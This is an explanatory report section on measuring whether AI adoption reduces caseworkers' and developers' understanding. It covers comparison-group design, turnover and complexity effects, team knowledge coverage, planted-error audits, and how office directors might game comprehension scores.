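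*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted AI coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them. It found no evidence that the groups had been diverging in the six months before adoption (p = 0.90). Such a result can also mean that the data were too sparse to reveal a divergence. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) therefore recommends checking how large a divergence the earlier data could have detected, and reporting how the conclusion would change if the trends had differed.

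An office's reason for adopting AI can also bias the comparison. A director may buy the system because three experienced caseworkers have just retired, and the office's score would then have fallen anyway. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) work out when such choices are compatible with parallel trends, the assumption that average scores in adopting and non-adopting offices would have changed by the same amount without AI. This depends on what drives adoption and how outcomes would have changed over time. The state could avoid most of this problem by choosing at random which offices get the system first.

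Precision depends more on the number of offices than on the number of caseworkers, because everyone in an office shares the same director, local rules and training. If the standard deviation of score changes between offices is 5 points, ten offices in each group give an estimated loss of 6 points with a 95 percent interval from a loss of about 11 to a loss of about 1. With three offices in each group, the interval would run from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 5.

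#### Secret use and disappearing comparison groups

Caseworkers in the comparison offices may use chatbots without telling anyone. Larsen and Moghaddam correct for this by dividing the measured effect by the share of the comparison group that doesn't use AI. If a third of the caseworkers in the comparison offices began using chatbots during the year, and lost as much understanding as those in the adopting offices, the 6-point gap would imply a true effect of 6 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 9 points.

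Eventually, there may be few people left who work without AI and can serve as a comparison group. Wheeler (2026) reports in *The Substrate Collapse* that METR ran into this problem when it repeated an experiment on how AI affects programmers' speed. Developers increasingly declined to take part because they were unwilling to work without AI, and METR could no longer estimate the effect reliably. A state that wants to measure how AI affects its offices would do best to start before most of them use it.

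The timing of follow-up tests also matters. He et al. found that projects adopting Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month. This gain disappeared after two months, but the increase in code complexity persisted. Understanding may take even longer to change, since experienced caseworkers already know the rules. Tests after three months, one year and three years would show more than a single test soon after adoption.

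### Separating turnover and complexity from the rest

The comparison removes ordinary turnover only if it affects both groups alike. Suppose the second round of tests in the 20 offices included these people:

| Offices | New staff | Their score | Staff who stayed | Their score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI | 30% | 47 | 70% | 67 | 61 |
| Did not adopt AI | 10% | 57 | 90% | 67 | 66 |

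If only 10 percent of the staff in the adopting offices had been new, with the same scores, their average would have been 65, a loss of 5 points instead of 9. The difference from the other offices would have been 2 points instead of 6. The remaining 4 points come from the extra turnover.

Whether those 4 points count as an effect of AI depends on why people left. The points belong in the total if caseworkers resigned because they disliked approving drafts all day, but not if many of them happened to reach retirement age that year. The office could ask people why they are leaving and check whether departures rose before or after it announced the system.

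Testing only those who stayed would avoid the problem but leave out the new recruits, who may be the people AI affects most. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, describe a similar statistical trade-off. Ignoring a change in the groups' membership biases the estimate, while allowing for a change that didn't happen makes it less precise. They propose a test to help researchers decide whether to allow for a change.

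Growth in complexity is harder to classify because AI can cause it, as He and colleagues found for software. If researchers adjusted the scores for complexity, they would hide one of the ways AI may reduce understanding. They could instead measure the effect of complexity separately by randomly assigning half of a group of recruits to learn the system as it was before AI and the other half to learn the current one. Both halves would get two days of training and answer similar questions. If the recruits who learned the current system scored lower, the system itself would have become harder to understand.

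Larsen and Moghaddam also found that scores that are ratios can falsely suggest improvement. They counted structural flaws, such as parts of a program that depend on each other in a circle. After projects adopted coding agents, the total number of flaws hardly changed (up 1.1 percent, well within chance). The number of flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7 percent, while the amount of code grew by 12.8 percent.

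A comprehension score can improve in the same misleading way. Suppose the office's system has ten components, such as the residence rule and the AI score. The staff understand six of them, or 60 percent, and nobody understands the other four. The office then adds ten simple online forms that everyone understands. The staff now understand 16 of 20 components, or 80 percent, but still nobody understands the original four. The report should give the number of components that nobody understands as well as the percentage.

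### What a team understands together

An average also doesn't show how knowledge is spread across a team. Suppose two employees each understand five of ten components, meaning each passed a short test on those five.

| What they understand | Average | At least one understands | Both understand | Coverage lost if one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same five components | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
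| Three shared components and two others each | 50% | 70% | 30% | 20 points |
| Five different components each | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50 points |

The pair who know different components can deal with twice as much as the pair who know the same ones, but each component depends on one person. If someone leaves, all three pairs end up at 50 percent, and the pair with full coverage suddenly loses half of it, possibly during a faulty payment run. The office should report how many components nobody understands, how many only one person understands, and how many at least two people understand.

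Software engineers have studied this risk using the *truck factor* (or bus factor), the smallest number of people whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it for 1,932 popular projects from who had written most of each file. It was one in 57 percent of the projects and two in another 25 percent. In 315 projects, or 16 percent, all the key developers counted in the truck factor had left at some point. Only 41 percent of those projects survived by attracting new key developers, usually just one person. Volunteer projects often can't hire a replacement. A benefit office can, but the new person still needs someone or something to learn from.

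These estimates rely on the assumption that people understand what they write. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated the effect of no longer counting some of that writing. In files with links to ChatGPT conversations, developers had copied an average of 39 percent of the code that ChatGPT offered. The researchers applied this rate to 24 well-known projects, removing 39 percent of the lines credited to developers in 10 to 50 percent of their files. Of 120 recalculated truck factors, 87 changed, and 86 of those fell, typically by two developers. The simulation shows how sensitive the estimates are to the assumption, but it does not measure how much the developers of those projects understand.

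Wheeler goes further, arguing that authorship can no longer show who understands AI-generated code, however carefully researchers adjust the figures. The record looks the same whether someone approved a module after studying it thoroughly or without reading a line, which is a good reason not to certify anyone's understanding from it. But authorship and understanding may still be related. In the error-search experiment by Oertel and colleagues, developers found errors much faster in code they had produced with a chatbot than in code they had never seen. Records of who approved what could still help an office decide whom to test first.

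Testing individuals also can't show whether they can combine what they know. The office could give a whole team a case like the delayed claim from the shelter and record whether they find the cause within a day. It could then repeat the exercise with a different case and one person absent.

Wheeler wrote in June 2026 that no instrument yet measured comprehension continuously for a whole system and a whole team. This is one researcher's assessment, and it concerns software, not benefit offices. Even the older truck factor, or bus factor, is not widely used. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) describes a survey in which 51 percent of participants knew the concept, but only 19 percent had ever been told the bus factor of a project they worked on. The quarterly audits in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues would come close to regular tracking, but they are a practitioner's proposal. The Survey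 of Adult Skills tracks a population's skills over time by testing a new sample in each cycle, but it measures general skills, not understanding of a particular institution.

### What adoption figures leave out

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that counting how many decisions AI drafts or how much code it writes, though an easier way to track its influence, doesn't distinguish uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. Even if everyone had AI write all their code, they might be getting more of what they want. An artist gains power from a tool that can realise a particular vision, but may gain much less from one that only offers outputs to pick from. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews, tests of how well people can predict the system, and checks on whether they approve AI decisions without examining them.

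Comprehension tests address part of this objection. If two offices use AI for 90 percent of their decisions, a test can show that staff in one of them can still predict the results and find mistakes. But a caseworker may understand that a refusal is wrong and have no authority to change it. Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to track the complexity of legislation has the same limit.

An office could test whether understanding has any effect by mixing invented claims with planted errors into its normal work and tracking what happens to the errors. Suppose two offices each receive 100 such claims.

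| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions drafted by AI | 90% | 90% |
| Planted errors that caseworkers report | 80 | 50 |
| Planted errors that the office corrects | 20 | 45 |

The two offices have identical adoption figures. Caseworkers in Office A notice more errors, but Office B corrects more than twice as many because its supervisors act on what caseworkers report. Office A needs to change who can overrule the AI, and more training would do little to help. Office B needs training because its caseworkers miss half the errors.

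A comment on the post points out that planted errors mostly catch the failures testers expect. Checking only whether people flag an error also misses institutional problems, such as staff who fear legal liability if they respond, or an office that takes months to act on a correct warning. Following each claim until someone corrects it would catch some of these delays.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used conversations with AI, rather than adoption figures, to track signs that users had taken on distorted beliefs or acted in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Signs of distorted beliefs rose markedly from June 2025. The data come from conversations that users had rated, so a change in who uses the AI or who leaves ratings could explain part of the rise. The method also suits individual users better than institutions, because a caseworker who approves an AI-written draft without comment leaves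 no conversation to study.

### Gaming the scores

Once budgets or promotions depend on comprehension scores, directors have a reason to raise the scores without improving understanding. Wheeler compares this to passing an exam without understanding the subject, and recommends treating any such score as an estimate that may be too high.

The office can most easily raise its score by training staff on the eight shared questions, which may lift their score on those questions from 62 to 82 percent. An outside tester could check how much of the gain is real by adding new questions of known difficulty. If scores on comparable new questions rise only from 62 to 66 percent, about 4 of the 20 points reflect better understanding. The tester can also keep the shared questions secret, publishing only those it is about to retire, and give each caseworker a different selection. Practice is harmless if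 the test consists of randomly chosen recent claims with the names removed, because staff would then prepare by learning to handle claims.

Directors can also choose who takes the test. Suppose 25 of an office's 40 caseworkers would average 80 percent and the other 15 would average 50 percent. The average for all 40 would be about 69 percent, but a director who tested only the first group would report 80 percent.

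The Survey of Adult Skills has strict rules against this kind of selection. According to NCES's *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes*, which describes how the United States ran the survey, each country must draw its sample from lists that cover at least 95 percent of the target population. An international consortium reviews exclusions and monitors the work from sampling to data processing. US interviewers noted features of each home before contacting anyone, so analysts could check whether people who didn't respond lived in different conditions from those who did.

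An outside tester could similarly pick names at random from the payroll and report how many people were absent. Suppose the tester picks all 40 caseworkers, and 36 of them take the test and average 75 percent. The average for all 40 must be between 67.5 percent, if the missing four would have scored zero, and 77.5 percent, if they would have scored 100. If ten were missing, the range would be 25 points wide. These rules protect against a biased sample, but they don't stop anyone from coaching the people chosen.

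A third option is to simplify only what the test measures, much as drafters can split sentences to improve a readability grade. The office might rewrite the income rule in plain language because the test always includes it, but leave the model's treatment of blank fields as confusing as before. The office gains less from doing this if the questions are drawn from all recent claims, including those that went to review. The tester should also compare the scores with a measure that staff can't improve by studying for the test, such as the share of wrong decisions that outside auditors find in a random sample. If comprehension scores rise for three years and that share stays the same, the tester has good reason to suspect the office has improved only its test results.
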